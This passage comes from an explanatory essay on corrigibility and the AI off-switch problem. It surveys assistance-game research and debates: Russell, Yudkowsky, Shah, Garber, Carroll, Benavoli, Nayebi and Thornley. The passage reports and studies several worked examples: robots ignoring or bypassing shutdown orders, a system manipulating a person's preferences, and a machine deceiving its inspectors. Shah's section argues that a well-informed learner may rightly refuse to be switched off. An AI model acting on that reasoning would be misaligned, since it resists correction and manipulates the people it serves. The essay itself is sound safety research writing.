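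The off-switch theorems assume that the robot has the correct posterior, so they don't cover these games. Carey's games show that the guarantee can fail without that assumption, but not how often it would fail in practice, since Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss for illustration. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* notes that, to its author's knowledge, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed that their result would survive such errors. But an off switch is mainly useful when something else has gone wrong, so one that works only when the prior and the program are correct has a serious weakness. *Human Control* (2023), a later paper on following human instructions, likewise concludes that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors in this kind of machine.

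### How wrong could a learner with a broad prior be?

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a learner would settle on values close enough to the true ones. In their 2022 exchange in Astral Codex Ten, they first discussed whether value learning makes the designers' task easier. The essay argued that someone still has to write the rules for inferring values and get them right the first time. Russell replied that the same complaint would apply to every algorithm. Writing a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

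Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. He objected that a machine with a wrong rule wouldn't let anyone correct it. If the designers left out one line of an otherwise perfect program, they couldn't put it back. Russell's analogy to a square-root program doesn't address this, because programmers who find an error in such a program can fix it and run it again.

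They also disagreed about how long a learner would stay cautious. Russell expected a learner with a weak prior to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it gradually converged on a person's values. Yudkowsky replied that the learner would stop doing this once further evidence wasn't worth gathering.

That point also depends on the prior, and a robot that underestimates the harm it could do will stop investigating too early. Bob's robot expects to gain 1 point for him by buying a packet. If it first found out for certain whether he valued smoking, it would buy only when he did, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so the information is worth 0.8 points. If getting the information would lose Bob 1 point, a robot that has only this packet to decide about won't seek it. If its prior had put the harm to an unwilling smoker at 15 points instead of 8, the information would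 be worth 1.5 points and the robot would seek it.

The blog post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* cites a theorem that the information an agent expects to gain goes to zero fairly quickly as the agent follows its chosen plan. Russell's cautious phase might then be short, and the learner would need to understand people's values well by the end of it.

Russell claimed that a slightly wrong learner would still serve people well, but he assumed a very small error. In his example, the prior excluded a person's true utility function but allowed one that was 0.1 per cent different, by which he meant that a machine maximising it would still give her at least 99.9 per cent of the utility she could have had. A comment on the blog post makes a similar point about a household robot, which doesn't need the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

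By Russell's definition, a 0.1 per cent difference can't do much harm, but it is unclear whether a learner's errors would be that small. As in the drinks machine example, a learner could match a person's behaviour perfectly and still be far from her values by that definition.

Yudkowsky expects the errors to be disastrous under every rule now known. He didn't prove this in the exchange, and the mathematical results show only that bad reward functions can fit the data, not that every known prior favours them. Arbital supports his view by noting that, as of 2017, critics had immediately found a flaw in every formal proposal. That is some evidence about the proposals people had made by then, but much weaker evidence about the proposals they could make.

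The article also says that with a correct rule, designers could let the machine learn and improve itself at any speed. They wouldn't need to program it to be cautious, because they could truthfully tell it that the world is fragile and that it would do better to learn for another month before attempting anything large.

### Is it enough for the prior to include the truth?

In 2022 the researcher Ivan Vendrov defended the use of uncertainty about utility against the problem of fully updated deference. He noted that Arbital's main example assigns zero probability to the true human utility function. Supporters of the approach agree that the prior has to include that function, so he treated its omission as a separate problem and asked what difficulty remained.

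Suppose the true function is among the three that the machine considers possible. The machine will then refuse to be switched off only if it expects to serve people better by staying on. Vendrov argued that if this expectation is right, the refusal is good for people, and if it is wrong, the machine has made a mistake of a kind that more capable machines should make less often. He concluded that the problem is a combination of bad priors and competitive pressure, since developers may select machines for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs. He didn't claim that the whole approach would work.

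Christiano replied that designers would still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers expect finding one to be very difficult, and they want machines to be correctable so that they don't have to find one. Christiano said that these researchers were mostly resigned to misspecified priors, unidentifiable human values, or both. They were therefore unhappy that Vendrov set the problem aside.

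Unidentifiability is the stronger part of this reply. Vendrov's argument assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers, but it also needs evidence that favours the truth. A robot that assigns 90 per cent probability to the mirrored explanation of the chess player and 10 per cent to the sensible one meets that assumption, but it will still help her lose. Greater intelligence won't change this, because the robot already predicts her moves perfectly. Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the machine's own rule for inferring values, so a machine with a bad rule might not be mistaken by its own standards.

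Vendrov thought he and Christiano might disagree only about how to explain the problem. He preferred to direct people to Christiano's work on goal inference and to Steinhardt and Evans, whose arguments address value learning directly. Christiano also reported a more optimistic view from a conversation with Russell. Even if inferring people's goals is hard in the long run, cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that designers always had a model of people good enough for their current machines. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI systems did much of the cognitive science. But the plan requires people to replace the old model whenever they have a better one, so it needs machines that accept edits.

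### Correcting the bias before and after deployment

Designers can change anything in a machine that isn't running yet or is too weak to resist. They can also recognise errors that behaviour would never reveal. If they can read the reward function that a robot has inferred from the chess player's games, they will see that it rewards losing, and they can reject it using the normative assumption that she wants to win.

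A participant in the discussion of Vendrov's argument suggested that designers routinely let a system learn what it can about human values, then examine the result before giving it to a powerful machine. Another participant agreed, but thought the machine should keep some uncertainty because the learning would probably be incomplete.

Inspection works only if people can interpret what the machine has learned and recognise its errors. This is harder if the machine's values are spread through a neural network with no labels. A machine might also try to deceive its inspectors. Arbital warns that a machine whose goals differ from people's has a reason to make them think it shares their goals. And designers cannot check the answers to some questions. For example, they might find that the robot expects felling an old tree to be worth +9 to a woman in ten years' time, although her choices will never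 show it. The designers may know no better than the robot whether that is right.

If a machine can resist edits, its designers would have to build in a willingness to accept them. Making it unsure of its own prior would give it no more reason to let anyone change that prior, because the doubt becomes part of the prior. Suppose Bob's robot gives even odds to two priors, one with a 90 per cent chance that he values smoking and the other with a 10 per cent chance. These average to 50 per cent, and the robot behaves exactly like one that started with a prior of 50 per cent.

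A machine that welcomed edits would need a different kind of doubt. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, it would treat the formula for its own uncertainty as possibly wrong, in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". It would reason about itself as its designers do, as unfinished and possibly containing mistakes it can't find. Nobody has shown how to express this mathematically. The article suggests that a simple principle may underlie this reasoning, but warns against relying on training to produce it, because a machine that accepted correction while weak might apply the principle differently as it became more intelligent.

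Another approach is to make people's edits part of the machine's goal. Astral Codex Ten compares a value learner to a machine that must serve whatever its designers have written on a paper in a sealed envelope. If its goal is what the paper said at the start, it has to treat any later change as tampering. If its goal is whatever the paper says at the time, a change isn't tampering, but the machine has a reason to get people to write something easy to achieve.

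Carey's suggestion depends less on the machine's beliefs. A small piece of software, simple enough for engineers to verify, would watch for a shutdown order and override everything else. Even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, the rest of the machine must have a slight reason to keep this software and no reason to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thought such a design was feasible but didn't produce one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a related design in which deference is a separate goal that takes priority over the task. Both proposals would let people shut down a machine with a bad prior and then edit the prior.

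Spizzirri doubts that repeated edits are enough. In his view, a set of values becomes dangerous when it stops responding to the process it governs, and occasional retraining only replaces one fixed set with a newer one. He would prefer machines whose whole way of understanding values could change as they deal with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build them. His objection is strongest for a machine that can do serious harm between edits or prevent the next one. If Bob's robot lets the programmer edit it every week, a bad prior leaves Bob with unwanted cigarettes for at most seven days before someone can correct it.

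## Can new situations and changing people keep deference worthwhile?

A robot that has worked for the same woman for twenty years may know how she likes every meal but have no idea whether she would want it to rewire her heating, because she has never had to decide about anything like it. Her past choices fit reward functions that assign different values to the rewiring, and her choice about it would rule some of them out. A year later, the robot will face the same kind of uncertainty about some other device.

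Doubts like this one make the best case for lasting deference in a machine that maximises expected utility. No single doubt has to last, as long as new ones keep arising from new options, changes in Harriet's values, or facts that she knows and the robot doesn't, such as that a neighbour's baby is asleep. In each case, her decision is informative because she would allow the action under some of the remaining possibilities and stop it under others. But waiting for her decision can't reveal permanently hidden values, because none of her choices depends on them.

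Suppose the robot faces a new action each week, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, as in the off-switch example. Letting an informed person decide gains the robot an average of 3.2 points each time. Last week's answer doesn't reduce this week's gain unless it helps the robot predict what she will say now.

### Predicting her answer

Old answers usually do help a little. Let *r* be the probability that the robot correctly forecasts the informed person's verdict, whether the action is good or bad. If it acts whenever it forecasts a yes and does nothing when it forecasts a no, the result is worth

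0.6 × 10 × *r* − 0.4 × 8 × (1 − *r*) = 9.2*r* − 3.2.

Asking her is worth 6, so the gain from asking is

6 − (9.2*r* − 3.2) = 9.2(1 − *r*).

This holds for any *r* above about 0.65. A robot with less accurate forecasts does better to ignore them and act at once, which yields 2.8, so it still gains 3.2 by asking.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Worth of the best choice without asking | Worth of asking | Gain from asking |
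|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 65 per cent | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80 per cent | 4.16 | 6 | 1.84 |
| 90 per cent | 5.08 | 6 | 0.92 |
| 99 per cent | 5.908 | 6 | 0.092 |
| 100 per cent | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If she loses 0.1 points for each question, the robot should stop asking once its forecasts are right more than about 98.9 per cent of the time. A smaller loss moves the stopping point closer to 100 per cent, but if the forecasts keep improving towards 100 per cent, any fixed loss eventually exceeds the gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their model, where a person who almost always switches the robot off gives it less incentive to wait.

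The robot can become this accurate without finding out what she values. After seeing thousands of households decide about trees, it might predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether she will keep hers, yet have no idea whether she cares about the birds in it or the husband who planted it. It may be as uncertain about her reward function as it was at the start. But asking her was worthwhile only because the robot was unsure what she would decide, so it now gains little by asking.

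A penalty for asking also affects which questions the robot drops first. At 90 per cent accuracy, asking gains 1.43 points when the robot has forecast a no, but only 0.55 when it has forecast a yes. If each question takes away 1 point, the robot will check the refusals it expects but act without asking whenever it expects her to agree. It therefore first drops the questions where a wrong forecast would lead it to do something she would have vetoed, rather than those where she would miss something good.

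New situations help keep deference worthwhile because they make the robot's forecasts less accurate. Suppose the robot can't forecast her answer at all in one unfamiliar decision out of fifty, and forecasts the other forty-nine with 99 per cent accuracy. If asking loses the robot 0.1 points, it will ask about the unfamiliar decision and act on its forecasts in the rest. This could go on indefinitely, provided the robot recognises unfamiliar decisions. If it believes its forecasts are 99 per cent accurate when they are 70 per cent accurate, it expects to lose 0.092 points by not asking and actually loses 2.76.

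She also has to understand the new situation well enough to judge it, and a plan to rewire the heating may be as unfamiliar to her as to the robot. More capable machines would probably forecast people's decisions better, but they would also create more options that nobody has faced and few people can judge. It is hard to predict which effect would matter more.

### People who change

Suppose a robot mows a lawn once a month. Mowing is worth +10 if the owner still wants short grass and −8 if she has come to prefer a meadow. She asked for short grass in January, and in any month there is a 0.5 per cent chance that she changes her mind. If *h* is the chance that she has changed her mind since the robot last asked, asking again gains 8*h*, which is 0.04 after one month, 0.08 after two and 0.12 after three. If asking subtracts 0.1 and the robot considers only the next mowing, it will ask again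 in April, and then about every three months for as long as she has a lawn.

This deference lasts even if none of her values are hidden, as long as she keeps changing her mind in ways the robot can't predict. But if she starts buying wildflower seed, the robot may be able to predict her answer, and it will then have less reason to ask.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which a person's preference can change in every round. She sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, then acts, and both receive the same reward. The assistant's learning method keeps a separate record, for each action she might take, of which responses have worked well. It gradually learns how to respond to her actions, but it can never ignore them, because her next preference may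 be different.

If she also follows a suitable method, their average reward approaches at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over *T* rounds, any average shortfall from that level shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/4), or as *T*^(−1/2) if the two agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage if a widely held assumption in computer science is true.

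The game shows how a person's signals can stay useful forever, but it has no off switch, so the assistant never has to choose between listening to her and silencing her. The assistant also sees the reward after every round. A value learner doesn't, and if it did, much of the ambiguity about her values would disappear.

The guarantee also requires that the preferences don't react to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game with three possible preferences, in which the person can send only two signals and the pair score a point if the assistant guesses the preference. In hindsight, some fixed code would always have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who chose each preference based on earlier play could limit the pair to being right in half the rounds, and the gap of one sixth would never close. People's preferences do respond to what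 assistants do, though not with the aim of defeating them.

People also change because they find out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) is about helping someone who is still learning this, such as a person trying different arrangements of her desk to see what works. It points out that a robot will infer the wrong preferences if it assumes her choices are already the best ones. A robot that knew she was experimenting would have less reason to trust her early decisions and a reason to wait for her later ones, which would reflect information she doesn't have yet.

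A machine's own actions can also change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting each action affect both the world and the reward function by which the person judges it. In one example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. He would hate this now, so the first exposure scores −100. But it would turn him into a believer, and each further exposure would then score +100. If each step is scored by his preferences at that step, and the interaction lasts more than two steps, the system's best policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

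Judging everything by his original preferences avoids that result, but if he already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and each either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

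This weakens the argument from changing values. If the mowing robot prefers mowing, perhaps because a meadow is harder for it to maintain well, it could spend the three months between questions praising short grass to its owner. When it then asked whether to mow, she would say yes and it would obey. She could still veto mowing, but the robot would have persuaded her not to.

Changing values also make it unclear which of a person's preferences an assistant should follow, and observing her next decision doesn't resolve this. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The assistant knows both preferences but still has to decide which request to follow. Carroll and colleagues found that describing the same mathematical model with a different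 story can make an influence seem welcome instead of sinister. The model alone may therefore not determine which preferences should count, and designers would have to supply a normative assumption.

### Facts that only one side knows

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information. Chance selects a situation, and the person and the robot each observe part of it. The robot then has the same three options as before, and the person is still perfectly rational.

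In their main example, a woman wants a robot to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether its code is legacy code, which suits the old version, or modern code, which suits the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

| | Robot has legacy code | Robot has modern code |
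|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on the old system, so she refuses, and +2 on the new system, so she agrees. The average result over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. She then makes the same decisions as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best the two can do. A robot that shares her goal therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes.

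If the robot could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. But the average would also be 2 if she told the robot which system she had and the robot then never deferred. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss. So her private knowledge gives the robot a reason to defer only until the robot learns it.

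A variant of the example shows that a robot does not always defer more to a person who knows more. In this variant, her system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the robot has code of type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot's best policy is to wait with both types. She agrees if the digit is 2 and refuses if it is 1, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. The robot's best policy is then to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. This avoids only the −5 and raises the average to 4/3. If the robot kept waiting with both types, she would make the same choices for each version, and the average would be only 7/6.

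Giving the robot less information or letting it say more can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding a single message to the robot's vocabulary turns a robot that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Their variant with types A and B still works if the person ignores what the robot's question implies. But a person who ignores this can end up worse off when she has more information, and the robot might then prefer to keep her less informed.

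In the variant, she gets more of what she wants when the robot waits less, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what she cares about, and then a robot that avoids her off switch to raise those payoffs is a concern. They don't know how often examples like theirs occur in practice. Their game also lasts only one round, and a robot that could learn her private facts over many rounds would presumably have less reason to defer.

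Nayebi's design avoids the effect by putting deference ahead of the task, so the robot waits regardless of what either player knows. In the file example, waiting would lower the average from 1.75 to 1 if the robot couldn't tell the human which code it had. Because its deference would come from that priority, the robot would defer even if it had no uncertainty.

### Would it matter if deference ended?

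Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks a value learner with enough at stake would study people for a very long time before acting on its conclusions. If a machine had a billion years to improve the universe, studying for a thousand years would take a millionth of that time and so forgo about a millionth of the value it could create. The study would be worth doing if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling that value, even if it produced only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

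Under the forecasting formula, high stakes also greatly delay the point at which the robot stops asking, but they don't prevent it. If the stakes in the +10/−8 example were a million times higher and the penalty for asking stayed at 0.1, the robot would keep asking until its forecasts were wrong less than once in 92 million times.

But a machine could study people without deferring to them. It could spend a thousand years learning with its off switch disabled, and a machine with a billion years ahead of it would lose far more by being switched off than a lawn-mowing robot would.

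Shah accepts that such a machine might not let people turn it off, and he doesn't think this is a flaw if it has learned their values correctly. When a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler don't grant the wish. He also doesn't mind that the machine would end up pursuing a fixed reward function. People rightly fear fixed reward functions because they expect designers to get them wrong, but this machine would have spent a very long time learning the right one. Russell gave much the same answer about Harriet's paperclips. On this view, requiring a well-informed learner to defer means requiring it to obey people even when it correctly predicts that they will regret the order.

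Shah's conclusion depends on the machine having the right human model and the right set of possible reward functions, and he says nobody knows how to specify either. He treats assistance games as a description of what people want from a machine, not as instructions for building one. He also doubts that the idea fits current AI training methods. Training constrains what a system does on its training examples, but many programs would do the same things on those examples, and only some of them would track their uncertainty about what people want.

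The objection to ending deference is that it leaves very little margin for error. A machine with a slightly wrong model of humans could finish its thousand years of study as confident as one with the right model. It would see itself as the parent and people as the toddler, and would no longer respect its off switch. Shah agrees that the margin might be narrow and considers this a real point against the approach. But he questions whether a small error could lead a machine to think that people don't mind being murdered, since there is so much evidence that they do.

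Evidence about larger questions is weaker. Someone who would love to live in a utopia will probably not spend today writing a computer program that creates one, and a learner that expects people to pursue their goals more or less rationally could wrongly conclude that they don't want one. Shah answers that people can also say what they want. The designers would need a good model of how far to believe them, and he suggests that they develop it with the help of AI while they can still turn the AI off.

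A surprising attempt to switch the machine off could reveal that something is wrong. Suppose the machine sees a one-in-a-billion chance that a woman will press its off switch if its model of her is right and she is thinking clearly. It also sees a one-in-a-million chance that its model is badly wrong, in which case she would press the switch half the time. If she presses it, the odds are 500 to 1 that the model is wrong, and the machine should let her switch it off. But suppose the machine also sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is confused, and expects a confused person to press the switch half the time too. Once she presses it, confusion is a thousand times more likely than a wrong model, so the machine will conclude that she is confused.

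## Would a different rule for choosing under uncertainty preserve deference?

Permanent doubt about values doesn't affect a robot's decisions because the robot averages over it. This assumes that the robot has a single prior and always maximizes expected utility. Both assumptions are standard, but philosophers and economists also study agents that violate one or the other. Some of these agents treat doubt differently from ordinary risk when evidence can't remove it.

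### Several priors instead of one

A designer may have no good grounds for choosing a particular value of *w*, the robot's probability that the chess player is rational and not reversed. The designer could then give the robot a set of priors that it keeps separate, with *w* ranging, for example, from 0.3 to 0.8. The robot updates each prior by Bayes' rule, but the player's games don't change any of them, so the range stays the same however many games the robot observes.

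The robot again has to decide whether to enter her in a tournament that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her. Waiting for her answer is still worth *w* − ½, which now ranges from −0.2 to 0.3. Entering her without asking and switching itself off are both worth 0 under every prior.

Each option has a range of expected values across the set of priors, so the robot needs a rule for comparing ranges. A worst-case rule judges each option by the lowest value in its range. A regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best one under each prior, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. (A similar kind of regret gave the half-maximal bound for a robot playing the chess player's games.) A robot with incomplete preferences prefers one option to another only if every prior in the set favours it, so it may neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally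 good.

| Option | Worth if *w* = 0.3 | Worth if *w* = 0.8 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for her answer | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Enter her without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Under the worst-case rule the robot doesn't wait, because waiting could be worth −0.2 and the alternatives are never worth less than 0. Under the regret rule it does wait, but only while these are its only options. Suppose it could also listen to her answer and do the opposite, which is worth 0.2 if *w* is 0.3 and −0.3 if *w* is 0.8. Waiting could then fall short of the best option by 0.4, and entering her unasked by only 0.3, so the robot stops waiting. It doesn't defy her, because that could fall short by 0.6.

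A robot with incomplete preferences can't rank waiting against entering her without asking, because waiting is better if *w* is above one half and worse if it is below. Adding 0.1 to the value of waiting would break a tie, but here it leaves the advantage of waiting anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4, so the robot still can't rank the two options. It therefore needs a default for when it is undecided. It will defer to her if the default is to wait, but not if the default is to carry on with its plan.

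The designers also have to choose the set, and they can't tell from her moves which set is right. If they include only values of *w* above one half, the robot waits under all three rules, and if they include only values below one half, it never waits.

### What counts as doing nothing

A worst-case rule can sometimes preserve the deference the optimists want. If the robot that offered to fell the old tree expected *m*, the hidden value of how the woman will feel in ten years, to be 9, it would fell the tree without asking.

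Suppose the robot's priors instead give *m* any value from −5 to 9. Felling the tree at once is worth 2.8 + *m*, which could be as low as −2.2. Letting her decide is worth 6 + 0.6*m*, which is at least 3. Dropping the idea is worth 0. Under a worst-case rule, the robot therefore asks her, whereas doubt about the hidden part made no difference to a robot that averaged over it. Once the robot can predict her answer, it again gains nothing by asking, but it will do what she would have said. The robot that expected *m* to be 9 would fell the tree even if it knew she wanted to keep it.

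But more doubt doesn't produce more deference. If *m* could be as low as −20, letting her decide could be worth −6, so the robot drops the idea without asking her and would refuse to fell the tree even if she told it to.

Suppose that a robot already waters the tree, which would die without water, and that losing the tree this way is worth the same to her as felling it. She may order the robot to stop. Letting her decide could again be worth −6, while watering the tree regardless is worth 0, so the robot ignores her order. The rule and the figures are the same as before, but the robot now goes against her wishes by continuing what it was already doing.

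Ambiguity about values therefore favours deference only if the default or the status quo does. In the off-switch game it does, because being off is worth exactly 0 whatever the person's values are. Switching off a robot that runs a hospital ward or a power station could have large effects, so being off is not guaranteed to be worth 0 there.

### When a robot would rather not ask

Changing the decision rule can also remove a machine's reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on a theorem about free information, which holds for an agent that has one prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. A machine that lacks any one of these features might not value learning, which was Neth's first objection to the off-switch argument.

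Suppose the chess tournament comes with a free lunch worth 0.1 to her. Before the robot hears anything, entering her is worth 0.1 under every prior, so under a worst-case rule it enters her. If it asks first and she says yes, the probability that the tournament is good for her becomes *w*, and entering her is worth anything from −0.3 to 0.7. If she says no, the probability becomes 1 − *w*, and entering her is worth anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The worst case is negative either way, so the robot would keep her at home and she would miss the lunch. If it can foresee this, it will prefer not to ask, even though asking does no harm in itself and the robot could ignore her answer.

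Neth also objects that a machine might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. This applies even to a machine that values learning. A different decision rule doesn't remove the doubt and can make it matter more, as the example of the worst-case robot with the chess player shows.

### When a person cannot rank her options

People have incomplete preferences too. Someone choosing between a warm house and a cheap one may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. A robot serving her must then learn several utility functions instead of one. Two papers from 2025 model this in the off-switch game.

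*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with a person with a single utility function. In a signalling game, one player sends a message about something she knows, and the other player acts on the message. Here the person sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options, and the robot estimates her utilities from it. The robot can then carry out a new action, keep the status quo, or let her choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot wants to maximise her utility, that she reports her choices honestly, and that both players know the robot's prior and how large her errors tend to be. Their main result has four cases.

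| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain of her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the robot's doubt is large enough compared with her errors |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a robot to defer to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. If a robot is penalised for sending messages and is certain of the person's utilities, it won't defer even to someone who makes no mistakes, so Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to be able to switch the robot off not to penalise it for asking.

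A second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), argues for incomplete preferences. Suppose one heating plan scores 9 for comfort and 3 for economy, and another scores 5 and 8. If a researcher forces the woman to choose, she has to weigh the two scores, and her weights may vary from day to day. With equal weights the second plan wins by 6.5 to 6, but if comfort counts for 60 per cent the first wins by 6.6 to 6.2. She will look inconsistent although she has made no mistake, and a robot that is certain of her utilities will stop deferring to her, as in the bottom left of the table. Benavoli and colleagues say this problem affects the comparisons used to train language models, because people usually aren't allowed to answer that two options are incomparable.

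If she can give that answer, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is again never dominated, meaning no other option beats it. But the robot still might not defer, because it takes no action when its options are incomparable. If it does ask her, in the model she keeps the status quo unless the new action is better. Both defaults make sense in this game because the robot proposes changes to something she chose herself. They would be less reassuring for the robot that waters the tree, because it isn't clear whether taking no action would mean turning off the hose or leaving it on.

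Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utilities to estimate, since estimating them is harder, but they don't prove this. They also keep a single prior. In reply to critics who think AI systems should use sets of probabilities, they argue that a robot can learn a person's incomplete preferences by ordinary Bayesian methods. The prior then still determines what the robot believes about any preferences that the person's choices don't reveal.

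### Ranking obedience above the task

Designers could instead make obedience a goal in its own right, so that a robot has a reason to shut down even if it is certain of what people want. The simplest way is to add a fixed bonus for obeying, but Benavoli and colleagues explain in their second paper why this isn't enough. If obeying an order to shut down earns 100 points and each remaining task is worth 30, a robot with four tasks left can earn 120 by ignoring the order and finishing them. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes every obedient plan infinitely good, so the robot can no longer rank those plans by how good their work is.

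Their solution is to rank obedience above the tasks, so the robot considers the tasks only when two plans are equally obedient. These are the non-Archimedean utilities of the title, in which no number of completed tasks outweighs one act of obedience. They recommend building the ranking in, because a robot might not learn it correctly from examples of people's choices.

A strict ranking works better for shutdown than for most moral rules. If "do not kill" came first, a robot might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, since every trip has a small chance of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think an order to shut down is clearer, and people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Someone still has to make sure the state after shutdown is safe.

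Nayebi works out a design of this kind in more detail, with five goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each goal has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart that higher goals outweigh lower ones. The first goal scores +1 if the robot waits for a person and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, a difference of 2. If the task's value always lies between −10 and +10, it can vary by 20, so deference needs more than ten times the task's weight, even before the goals in between are counted. Weights can enforce a strict ranking here because the design assumes a limit on how much the task can be worth.

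Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round is always to wait when waiting is possible. The result holds even if the person makes mistakes, and learning more about her doesn't lead the robot to stop deferring. It would wait for the chess player's answer whether *w* was 0.3 or 0.8.

However, at *w* = 0.3 the robot estimates that waiting is worth −0.2 to her. A design that guarantees obedience gives up the benefit of overruling people when they are wrong. According to *The Veto Variable*, Milli and colleagues found that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a machine that acts on her underlying preferences can do better for her than one that follows her literal orders.

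Nayebi proves that a robot can obey people without benefiting them, and vice versa. The proof that people also benefit from this design assumes that they switch the robot off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. The first assumption requires people to judge the robot's actions, and the second again requires a safe default.

### Having no preference about shutdown

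A robot might also leave its off switch alone because it has no preference about how long it runs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this idea in response to his own theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent stops the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and presses the button itself if it prefers what would happen after one. One assumption is that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, which rules out the regret rule. Another is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects.

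Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Making it indifferent to length wouldn't work. If a coin-collecting robot regarded a long run with five coins as exactly as good as a short run with one, and also as exactly as good as a short run with two, it would have to regard one coin as exactly as good as two and would have no reason to collect the second. With incomplete preferences, it can prefer two coins to one in a short run while having no preference between either and the long run. If tampering with the button would then lose it a coin whatever the length of the run, the robot has a reason not to tamper, even if it has no doubt about its objective.

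Designers still have to decide what the robot does when it has no preference. The training method that Thorstad examines rewards it for choosing at random between the available game lengths. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the robot presses a button that postpones shutdown. An ordinary robot presses the button and collects both coins, but Thornley's robot presses it only half the time. If the short game offered one coin and the long game a hundred, Thornley's robot would average 50.5 coins instead of 100. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes on the grounds that you will have more money whether or not you end up in jail. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

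A robot that never values extra time loses good reasons to keep running as well as bad ones. Thorstad doubts that this sacrifice is worthwhile, because he thinks the theorem doesn't show that machines would resist shutdown when it matters most. The theorem covers an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request would be evidence that continuing might be disastrous, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would mind ignoring it. Someone who still expects the agent to cause a catastrophe needs a further argument that it is badly confused or doesn't care.

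Thorstad's first point repeats the off-switch argument, so it depends on the robot's model of the human. A robot with *w* = 0.3 would treat the chess player's request to stop as a sign that it should continue. He also discusses only existential catastrophes, which people have made very clear they don't want. His reply is weaker for mistakes like buying Bob's cigarettes, where the evidence about what Bob wants is much less clear.

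### A goal that allows its own replacement

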